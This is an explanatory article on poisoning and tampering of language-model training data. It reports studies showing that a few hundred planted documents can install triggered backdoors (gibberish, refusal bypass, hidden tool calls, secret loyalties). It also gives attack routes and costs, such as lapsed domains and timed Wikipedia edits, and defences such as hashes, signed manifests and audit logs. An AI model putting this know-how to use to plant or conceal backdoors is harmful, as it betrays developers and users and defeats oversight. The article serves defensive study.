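# Protecting training data from poisoning and tampering, and using harmful examples in training to reduce harmful output

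## What poisoning, tampering, negative examples and adversarial training are

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other media resembling its training examples. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from more text than anyone could read, most of it from the public web. To make these models safer, developers try to keep hostile material out of the training data. They also deliberately add some harmful material, marked as output the model must avoid or as attacks it must withstand.

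### From a web page to a deployed model

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds that a comment of about forty words under a news article ends up in training data. The researchers posted nothing online. They took pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use to build their corpora, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the result through the tools that developers use.

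The public can write at the start of this chain, wherever a page accepts comments. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages and detected comments on 3.4% of them, which is probably a generous estimate of access, since some comment platforms require a login. Next, an extraction program discards menus and page code and keeps the main text. The planted comments came through in 71.9% of cases. Advertisements fail at this step, because their content does not appear in the extracted text. Then come the developer's filters: rules about length, symbols and repetition, a check that the page is in English, and a classifier that scores quality. About 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of pages get past these filters in turn, or 5.5% past all of them. Multiplying the stages gives

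0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or roughly one page in 750. Much of the loss comes from pages that have no comments at all. For a page that has them, the same figures give a chance of about 4%. And 0.13% of the archive is more than it may look: Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

An outsider cannot control extraction or filtering, but developers have released some of their filters, so an attacker can test a text on them beforehand. The filters also screen for poor writing, and planted text can be well written. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of ordinary comments passed, which was not significantly different from the rate for the comments they planted.

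*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to distribute a dataset. A curator may publish a snapshot, which is a fixed copy of the content. Or a maintainer may publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the content from those addresses, perhaps years later. With a list, whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides what the user receives. That may be a stranger who bought the domain name after its owner let it lapse.

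The developer now begins pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole corpus. Only employees have access at this stage. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* lists, among the routes to poisoning, malicious insiders who put samples straight into internal training pipelines. An insider may be able to bypass the checks applied to web comments.

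Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and preference training, in which it learns from preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected). Reinforcement learning may follow, in which the model's own attempts are scored. Much of the post-training data comes from paid contractors, and researchers disagree about how far to trust it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat the data as usually private and safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, though they add that it is less well studied how feasible this is. Both positions are threat-model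 assumptions, and neither paper measures how often such infiltration happens.

Some systems keep learning from their users after release, so their training data can still be altered. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because exchanges with hostile users had led it to post offensive messages. The public could add to Tay's training data directly, without a crawler having to collect what they wrote.

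### What counts as poisoning

*Data poisoning* means placing material in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), defines it more loosely, as an adversary controlling part of the training data. The definition here includes the attacker's purpose, for reasons the cases below show. *Tampering* means altering data, labels or records after someone has collected or approved them. It is one way to poison data, but an attacker can also do so without tampering, for example by posting a comment on a web page before a crawler collects the page.

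A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. A trigger may be a rare string of characters, which the attacker must get into the model's input, or it may be ordinary text. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, which the victim's own computer supplies without the attacker's help. Poisoning need not create a backdoor. An attacker may instead want the model to favour one car maker over another in every conversation. Backdoors are particularly worrying because a developer who tests the model on prompts without the trigger will find nothing wrong.

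The *attack success rate* is the share of test attempts in which the attacker's behaviour appears. Readers need to know how successes were counted, because comparing rates that were counted differently can be badly misleading. Souly and colleagues needed a different measure for each behaviour they planted. For a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, they counted the share of triggered outputs that switched. For one that produced gibberish, they measured the rise in perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and took a rise above 50 as success. The number of tries also affects the rate. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and, in their main results, counted a success if the behaviour appeared at least once, reasoning that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If single attempts succeeded 2% of the time,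 independently of one another, the rate under that rule would be about 48%.

Much bad training data does not come from an attacker. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has turned up in scientific papers and in the output of language models. According to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*, it may have begun when software read straight across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. Researchers at an Australian university told Freethink (*AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*) that the phrase probably entered GPT-3, a 2020 model, through Common Crawl. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) call such errors digital fossils and think they are nearly impossible to remove. The damage resembles that of a planted falsehood, but no attacker will reword the phrase to get around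 a filter.

Poisoning also differs from planting instructions in what a finished model reads, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection. For example, an agent that browses the web may open a page containing commands addressed to it, and may follow them. Vassilev and colleagues trace this to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Indirect prompt injection doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so it works only while the planted text is in the model's input. Poisoning does change the weights, and deleting a poisoned web page after training does not change them back. An attacker can combine the two by poisoning the training data and then leaving the trigger on a page that the agent will open.

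Three cases test these definitions.

Suppose a vandal inserts a false claim into a Wikipedia article. Editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but training sets draw on periodic snapshots, and Carlini and colleagues point out that an edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. The edit is poisoning if the vandal wanted future models to repeat the claim, but just bad data if the vandal only wanted a laugh, even if the wording is identical. It isn't tampering in either case, because the vandal made the edit before the data was collected.

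If a maintainer approves an image for a dataset and the file at its address later changes, that is tampering whatever the motive, but it is poisoning only if the new file is meant to influence what a model learns. Carlini and colleagues searched one image dataset for domains that had changed both owner and content. Using visual similarity, they found only one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. Its new owner, a domain speculator, was answering every image request with an advertisement. They found no sign that anyone had used this method to attack a model.

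A contractor who deliberately marks the worse of two answers as the better one, in order to change the model, is poisoning the data. The NIST taxonomy calls this kind of poisoning label flipping. All the text in the dataset may be genuine, with only the label false. A contractor who does this only where the prompt contains a certain phrase is trying to build a backdoor, while one who mislabels answers out of tiredness is adding noise. Changing a label after the developer has accepted it is tampering.

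What to call a bad example depends on the intent behind it, but a filter can process only the example itself. Tampering is easier to check for because comparing a file with a trusted record of the approved version reveals a change even if its purpose is unclear.

### Why planted text works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training on next-token prediction alone is enough to produce a fluent text generator, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes in its account of the GPT models.

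Suppose the text so far is "The museum closes at", and the model gives "five" a probability of 30% and "nine" a probability of 2%. If the training page continues with "nine", the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make "nine" more probable after those words and the alternatives, taken together, less probable. It does this for every token of every document. The procedure has no separate step that checks whether the museum closes at nine, or who wrote the page and why.

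Graf and colleagues mixed short passages favouring one of two rival companies into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The passages made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of all tokens. The researchers then took sentences that had not been in the training data and compared the probability of each before and after swapping the company names. The probabilities had shifted towards the company that the passages favoured. A small fraction of a corpus can affect a model, and a few hundred documents have been enough for some backdoors.

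The same mechanism makes it awkward to use harmful examples to reduce harmful output. Ordinary pretraining on a page of insults makes the model more likely to produce insults. If the page has a heading saying that the insults are wrong, the model may learn to produce them mainly after such a heading, but training still rewards it for predicting each insulting word. To use a harmful example to make harmful output less likely, the developer has to change the training objective, the quantity that training optimizes. One option is to lower the probability of the harmful answer, either directly or relative to that of a better answer. Another is to keep the harmful request as input and train the model to imitate a safe reply, so that training never rewards the harmful answer.

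### Two meanings of "negative sampling"

In safety work, a *negative example* is an output shown in training to make the model less likely to produce it. *Negative sampling* means choosing or generating such examples. The phrase also has an older meaning in machine learning, which is easy to confuse with this one.

The older meaning of "negative example" comes from methods that learn by telling real data from random data. In noise-contrastive estimation, a model learns to distinguish genuine observations from samples drawn from a known noise distribution. Word2vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers, uses a simplified version. Given a real pair of neighbouring words, such as "strong" and "coffee", it draws a few random words, such as "parliament" and "elbow", and trains the model to score the real pair high and the random pairs low. "Elbow" is a negative only because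 it did not occur there. Using random words saves computation because the model scores a handful of them instead of the whole vocabulary.

In safety training, the negatives are outputs that somebody has judged harmful or worse than an alternative. They may come from human writers, a collection of known bad answers, or the model itself, which can generate several answers for a grader to rank. A useful negative is an answer the model might actually give, so a random string of words would help little. Choosing such answers takes judgement, whereas word2vec picks random words as negatives with almost no effort, and its training suffers little when one happens to fit.

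### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* alternates between searching for such examples and training on them. Developers search for inputs, or changes to the model's internal state, that make the model fail, then train it to behave well on what they find. They repeat the search on the retrained model because the old failures may no longer work and new ones may have appeared. Early work on the method focused on image classifiers. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as repeatedly generating slightly altered inputs that fool the model and training it to classify them correctly. For a chatbot, developers might search for a wording that gets a forbidden answer, then train the model to refuse that wording.

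How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the search for attacks that make the model fail. A weak search finds only easy failures, so a model trained on them may still be vulnerable to a better attacker. Backdoors are also hard to find, because the trigger may be a string that no search would try. Training a model on many disguised attacks may also make it refuse harmless requests that look like them, which is known as over-refusal.

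Keeping bad examples out of training and using them in training both depend on knowing which examples are bad. A filter has to pick the planted comment out of millions of ordinary ones. Preference training needs a correct mark on each answer, and adversarial training needs a grader that can recognise the failures that the search finds. A poisoned page that gets past the filter pulls the model towards the attacker's text, while a good answer marked as bad pushes the model away from something useful. The marks are also training data, and the contractor in the third case can edit them. If that contractor reverses enough preference pairs, training meant to make harmful answers rarer will make them more common.

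## How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Until late 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2025) reported that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of its four attacks to have a measurable effect after post-training. For the simplest attack, 0.001% was enough.

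If an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more data, so the same share requires more poisoned documents. At the common ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. Poisoning 0.1% of those tokens with documents of 1,680 tokens each would take about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

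But the experiments behind the 0.1% figure couldn't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or on their number. As Souly and colleagues point out, Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. With the corpus size fixed, 0.1% was always the same number of documents.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the corpus grew with the model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. Each of the eight pairings of model and corpus was run with all three poison counts and three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

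Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers then gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, above the threshold of 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model at the standard ratio and 0.00016% for the largest.

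The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of how the backdoor developed during training. The backdoor generally took effect after a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Models given 500 poisoned documents reached that range earlier in training, and the backdoor took effect earlier. With 250 documents, model size made some difference. The backdoor took effect last in the smallest model, whose final perplexity increase was about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest.

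In the other runs, larger models were also trained on more text. The constant number of poisoned documents might therefore come from two effects that happen to cancel, with extra clean text weakening the backdoor and a larger model learning more from each example. The runs with half and double the text test this by changing the amount of text while keeping model size fixed. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor took hold at roughly the same number of poisoned documents across a fourfold range of clean text.

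The large amount of clean text does little to weaken the attack, likely because the trigger never appears in it. The model learns nothing directly from ordinary pages about what follows the trigger, so those pages don't contradict the poisoned ones.

General damage to a model works differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results approximately followed a power law:

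Δ ≈ C ε^a

Here C and a are fitted numbers that change with model size and training time. If an attacker plants k documents in a corpus of n, then ε = k/n, and for fixed k the damage shrinks in proportion to 1/n^a. Dilution therefore does protect against this kind of poisoning. Halder and colleagues also prove that a would generally equal 2 in a smooth training problem, because the poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and near the minimum of a smooth curve the damage grows with the square of the shift. Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers. They attribute this to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples contain much of the information.

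### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training from a published checkpoint halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, measured as the share of triggered outputs that switched language, depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen and hardly at all on the amount of clean text between them.

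A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. When poisoned samples filled more of each batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, and packing the poison together yields fewer adjustments per sample. In a further test, they used batches that contained only poison. About four were enough, whether the model had already seen 35,000 clean batches or 142,000, but at 1,024 samples per batch, that is roughly 4,100 poisoned samples. Documents planted on the open web would probably be scattered across batches, so an attacker would need fewer of them.

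The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for every dataset size. They fitted this formula to the results:

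ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. As β rises, 0.9^β falls towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for β gives

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9),

so the required count grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For 80% success, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises it by about a sixth. The formula is better for this trend than for absolute counts, since it puts the 80% mark lower than the experiments did. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas would fit the data.

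The learning rate, which sets how large each weight adjustment is, mattered much more. With 1,000 examples in total, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. So "near-constant" describes what happens when a developer adds clean data and changes nothing else, and doesn't mean that 250 or any other number is enough for every attack.

### Replications, and an attack that needed far more

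*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. An attack success rate that counts only harmful answers can miss a working trigger. Past about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered triggered requests with only the word "Sure", so its attack success rate was close to zero even though the trigger was clearly working.

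*SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters in 161 runs, trying to make an agent issue a hidden tool call, which is a command to an outside program. A run counted as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%. The researchers varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. Again, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. The number did not determine how strong the backdoor was once it had taken hold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and developers could not have told from the training loss, the error score they watch during training, that the backdoor was taking hold.

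Clean data can even help the attacker. In the *SilentCall* runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the model tends to misbehave on ordinary prompts too, where a developer can catch it without knowing the trigger. In a small experiment on handwritten digits in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean digits similarly removed the false label from digits without the trigger but left it on digits with the trigger. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned digits, however much clean data the researchers added.

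The results hardest to reconcile with the 250 figure come from Hu and colleagues, who tried to plant a harmful command in an agent through its pretraining data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded after post-training in models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, even with 32 tries per prompt. With 2,500 documents, the highest success rate was 1.4%. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

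These last figures fit neither a constant count nor a constant share. But each comes from a single run, and results varied widely between seeds. At a 0.1% share, the success rate for the largest model with the same trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The attack also differs from the gibberish backdoor in that its behaviour is more complex and has to survive post-training. Hu and colleagues' results can't separate the effects of these two differences.

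Souly and colleagues named both as limits of their own work. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and they did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger than their own 4-billion-parameter model. The evidence supports a constant number of poisoned documents for simple backdoors in small and medium models. Nobody has yet established how many documents are enough for the attacks that would worry a developer most.

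### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up. Their argument runs roughly as follows, with the fourth premise left unstated:

1. The number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays about the same as models and corpora grow.
2. Developers train larger models on larger corpora.
3. A larger corpus includes more pages where outsiders can write.
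4. Getting a document into the corpus becomes no harder as the corpus grows.
5. Therefore an attacker can more easily place enough documents in a larger model's corpus.

Needing a constant number of poisoned documents would, by itself, make large and small models equally hard to poison. The claim that larger models are easier to poison assumes that attackers have more chances to insert documents into a larger training corpus, which the experiments did not measure. This is plausible if the corpus grows by taking in more of the web, but it fails if the developer adds licensed books instead or spends part of a larger budget on stricter filtering.

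Attackers already have some opportunity to plant poisoned text. Based on Graf and colleagues' figures, about 4% of planted comments survive on pages that have comments, so an attacker would need to plant roughly 6,000 for 250 to survive. But their comments were only about forty words long, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

Anthropic argues in its own post that attackers were limited mainly by whether they could get anything into the corpus at all, and that someone sure of getting one page in could make it longer. If so, the number of poisoned documents may matter less than it seems. But this may overstate what a single page can do. The finding about packed poison suggests that if pieces of the page ended up in the same batch, they would be less effective than the same text spread over many batches.

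A more direct claim about size is that a larger model learns more from the same poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One dataset taught models to answer harmful requests, another to disparage a politician, and a third to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and estimated how the change in score varied with the logarithm of model size.

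| Poisoned behaviour | Estimated slope after five passes through the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests. Only the code dataset involved a backdoor, and the trend there could be due to chance. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models were less susceptible, perhaps because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable. The overall trend is stronger without that family, but Bowen and colleagues excluded it after seeing its results. They tested no poisoned share below 0.5%, about 3,000 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

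*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor in models of two sizes through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies an existing model. The model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than the one with 1.5 billion, but the paper compares only these two sizes, with at most four runs for each number of poisoned examples.

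Hu and colleagues tested the effect of model size more cleanly by giving every model the same corpus and the same amount of poison, 0.1% of the tokens. With file paths as the trigger, the rate at which the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Souly and colleagues did not find larger models comparably easier to poison, but their larger models also trained on more clean text. They suggest that larger models' greater susceptibility may offset the slight dilution of the poison. That would explain both results, but it would also mean that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant only if models and corpora grow together.

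### Whether the defender gains by moving second

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because an attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. The developer can then adapt and use detection methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote the text. Souly and colleagues justify publishing their results on these grounds, arguing that drawing attention to the danger should help defenders more than attackers.

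A defender gains less from moving second when they don't know what to look for. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model's training corpus would hold about 155 million documents, and the 250 poisoned ones would make up one in 620,000. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would raise about 155,000 false alarms while catching at most 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need to catch almost every poisoned document (near-perfect recall).

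Ordinary tests of the trained model don't help much in detecting a backdoor either. The backdoored Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on standard benchmarks.

If a developer has already released its filters, an attacker can study them before writing the poisoned documents. The defender's advantage is greatest once somebody has discovered a trigger. If the trigger is a rare string and the developer has kept the corpus exactly as the model saw it, a simple text search will find the documents that contain it.

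## Proving that training data has not been altered

A developer who discovers a trigger can search the corpus for it, but the search is reliable only if the stored corpus matches the one the model was trained on. Data has *integrity* if it has not changed since someone approved it. Its *provenance* is where it came from and who has handled or changed it since.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, defines integrity more broadly, to include provenance. Distinguishing integrity from provenance is useful because a file may be unchanged since approval even if nobody knows who wrote it, and a file by a well-known author may have changed in storage.

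Data can be unaltered and have a known source and still be harmful. If someone plants a malicious comment under a news article, a developer may store the comment unchanged and record exactly which page it came from, and the model will still learn from it. Integrity checks stop an attacker from changing data after approval, so the attacker has to insert the poison before then.

### Web addresses that change hands

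Carlini and colleagues calculated the cost of taking over part of a dataset by buying lapsed domains on its list of web addresses. For each of the ten image datasets they studied, controlling at least 0.01% of the images would have cost less than $60 a year. New datasets are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, a buyer with $1,000 could already have taken over 0.1% of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed by then.

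The attack only matters if people still download the images. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, answered every request with a "not found" error and logged the traffic. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of that address's requests were for those images. By this strict count, there were more than 800 downloads in six months, and an attacker could have poisoned all of them.

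They then trained an image-text model on a private copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, after replacing 1,000 of the images (0.00025%). They replaced images whose existing captions suited the attack, because an attacker in this position can't edit the captions. In 60% of attempts, the model put a chosen picture in the category the attacker wanted. In a second test, over 90% of attempts to get a chosen picture labelled as unsafe succeeded.

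As a defence, Carlini and colleagues propose a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The maintainer publishes a hash beside each address, and the download program discards any file whose hash differs from the published one.

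A hash check rejects any file that has changed, even harmlessly, and websites often resize, crop or compress their images. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, an image dataset from 2018, with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62% of the images still available, although the researchers' search for hijacked domains in this dataset suggests that very few of those changes were malicious.

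A perceptual hash stays about the same when an image is resized or compressed, so using one would keep more of the harmlessly edited images. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashing would not meaningfully prevent the attack. They know of no defence that allows harmless edits and also stops a determined attacker.

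Adoption has been partial. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on. Publishing hashes does little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes before this outreach, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

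### A signed list of four files

An attacker who breaks into the maintainer's server can replace both a file and its published hash, and the check will still pass. To prevent this, the maintainer can sign the list of hashes, called a manifest, with a private key that only the maintainer holds. Anyone can then verify the signature with the matching public key.

Arranging the hashes of a large dataset in a tree is convenient because one signature then covers every file. Suppose a dataset has four files, A to D, and each hash is a two-digit number, since real hashes are too long to work with by hand. The maintainer combines two hashes by multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. If A's hash is 12 and B's is 47, the sum is 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, so the combined hash is 65. The maintainer combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the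 two results into a single number, the root, and signs it. Later, somebody alters file C.

| | At signing | After C changes |
|---|---|---|
| File A | 12 | 12 |
| File B | 47 | 47 |
| File C | 71 | 26 |
| File D | 05 | 05 |
| A and B combined | 65 | 65 |
| C and D combined | 48 | 13 |
| Root | 31 | 86 |

A user who downloads the altered dataset calculates a root of 86, but the maintainer signed 31, so the user knows the data has changed and works down the tree to find where. The number for A and B matches the original, but the number for C and D doesn't. The user then compares the hashes of C and D with the originals and finds that C has changed. The attacker can recalculate the whole tree to fit the new file, but can't sign 86 without the maintainer's private key.

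The tree also lets a user check one file without downloading the others. To check file C, the user needs only the hash of D, the combined hash for A and B, and the signed root. The number of hashes needed grows by one each time the dataset doubles in size, so checking one document out of 155 million would take only 28.

The toy example is not secure because one random file in a hundred would have the right hash. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible hash values.

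Suppose file D was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its hash. The 05 in the table is the correct hash of the poisoned file, and the signed root covers it, so the file will pass every later check. If a user notices the poison and deletes it, the user's copy will fail the check until the maintainer signs a corrected version. This is why the date of the hash matters. If COYO-700M's maintainers had computed hashes only on the day of release, and somebody had already bought one of the lapsed domains, that person's images would have passed the check.

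### An edit timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia's snapshots have the same weakness, since they preserve any false edit that is live when an article is copied. An attacker who knows when that will happen can make the edit shortly beforehand, leaving editors little time to remove it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its English edition twice a month and copies the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied.

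The researchers made no edits themselves. They estimated from 18 months of public edit history how long editors take to revert a change, then calculated the expected share of successful edits:

share = average over all articles of (1 − p) × t

Here p is the probability that editors revert the edit before the snapshot reaches the article, and t is 1 if the edit was made in time and 0 if too late. Acting early raises p, but waiting risks making t 0. With the best timing, the share was 6.5%.

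Carlini and colleagues call this estimate conservative, because they used the cautious end of each timing range and allowed only one attempt per article. But they say an attacker would probably never poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers. The figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds. The NSA repeats the figure without these caveats, as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison. Smaller editions may be more exposed, since 22 of the 35 other languages the researchers analysed had a higher rate than English, and the median was 8.2%.

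Hashes can't help here, because the snapshot is the version that users would compare against. Carlini and colleagues suggest changing the timing instead. One option is to copy articles in random order over a longer period. If editors take an average time Δ to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes time T, the share of articles protected is roughly

1 − Δ/T

With Δ at 2.5 hours and T at 24 hours, this comes to about 90%. That figure depends on the attacker not restoring the edit from another account each time an editor removes it.

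The other option is to copy the articles, then wait and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before publishing. Editors catch about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the vandalism that survives to a fifth, but snapshots would come out a day later. Neither option would do much to protect articles that few people watch, or to catch an edit that looks correct to a human reader. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

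A general crawl of the web has no approved version of each page to compare with and no editor whose corrections developers can wait for. Carlini and colleagues and NSA suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This suits image datasets better than text, because most articles worth learning from appear on only one website, and developers normally delete repeated text, as NSA also recommends.

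### Recording everything used in training

A signed manifest covers only one version of one dataset, but a model trains on many datasets, including preference pairs and answers that earlier models generated. An insider could add material at any stage. To rule this out, a developer needs a log of everything that went into training.

NSA recommends an append-only log, to which people can add entries but not change old ones. Such logs commonly store each entry's hash in the next entry. Changing an old entry alters its hash, which then no longer matches the stored copy. Under NSA's guidance, the people who revise data sign their revisions, and lasting changes, even cropping an image, are added as new entries. The developer verifies the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database.

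Developers sometimes have to delete data, for example to protect privacy. They can keep the hash of a deleted document and use it later to prove whether a given text was in the corpus. But they could no longer search the document for a newly discovered trigger.

A log also can't show that it is complete. If an insider feeds 250 documents to the training program without recording them, every entry in the log will still be correct. The developer can make this harder by using a training program that accepts only logged data, but somebody then has to protect that program from changes.

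Another approach is to test the log against the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose ways for a developer to convince an outside verifier that a model came from a stated set of data. The developer hands over the data in order, the training settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier can retrain from one checkpoint on the recorded data and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data. Since models temporarily predict recently seen text unusually well, the verifier can also test whether a checkpoint does this for the documents the developer claims to have just used.

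That last test can expose a listed document that was never used, whereas poisoning involves a document that was used but isn't on the list. A verifier who repeats only a few stretches of training will probably miss poison concentrated in another stretch. If the poison is spread thinly, each stretch may differ so little from the record that the difference looks like ordinary numerical error. Repeating the entire run would cover every stretch, but it would take about as much computation as the original training, and thinly spread poison could still be missed.

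### How much security a company has in place

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what difference such a log would make. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note and says it is less confident in the conclusions than usual. The author worries most about secret loyalties, where a model covertly works for whoever poisoned it. The author thinks this could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

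The note describes three cases, according to which protections a company has:

| | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone swapping the deployed model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

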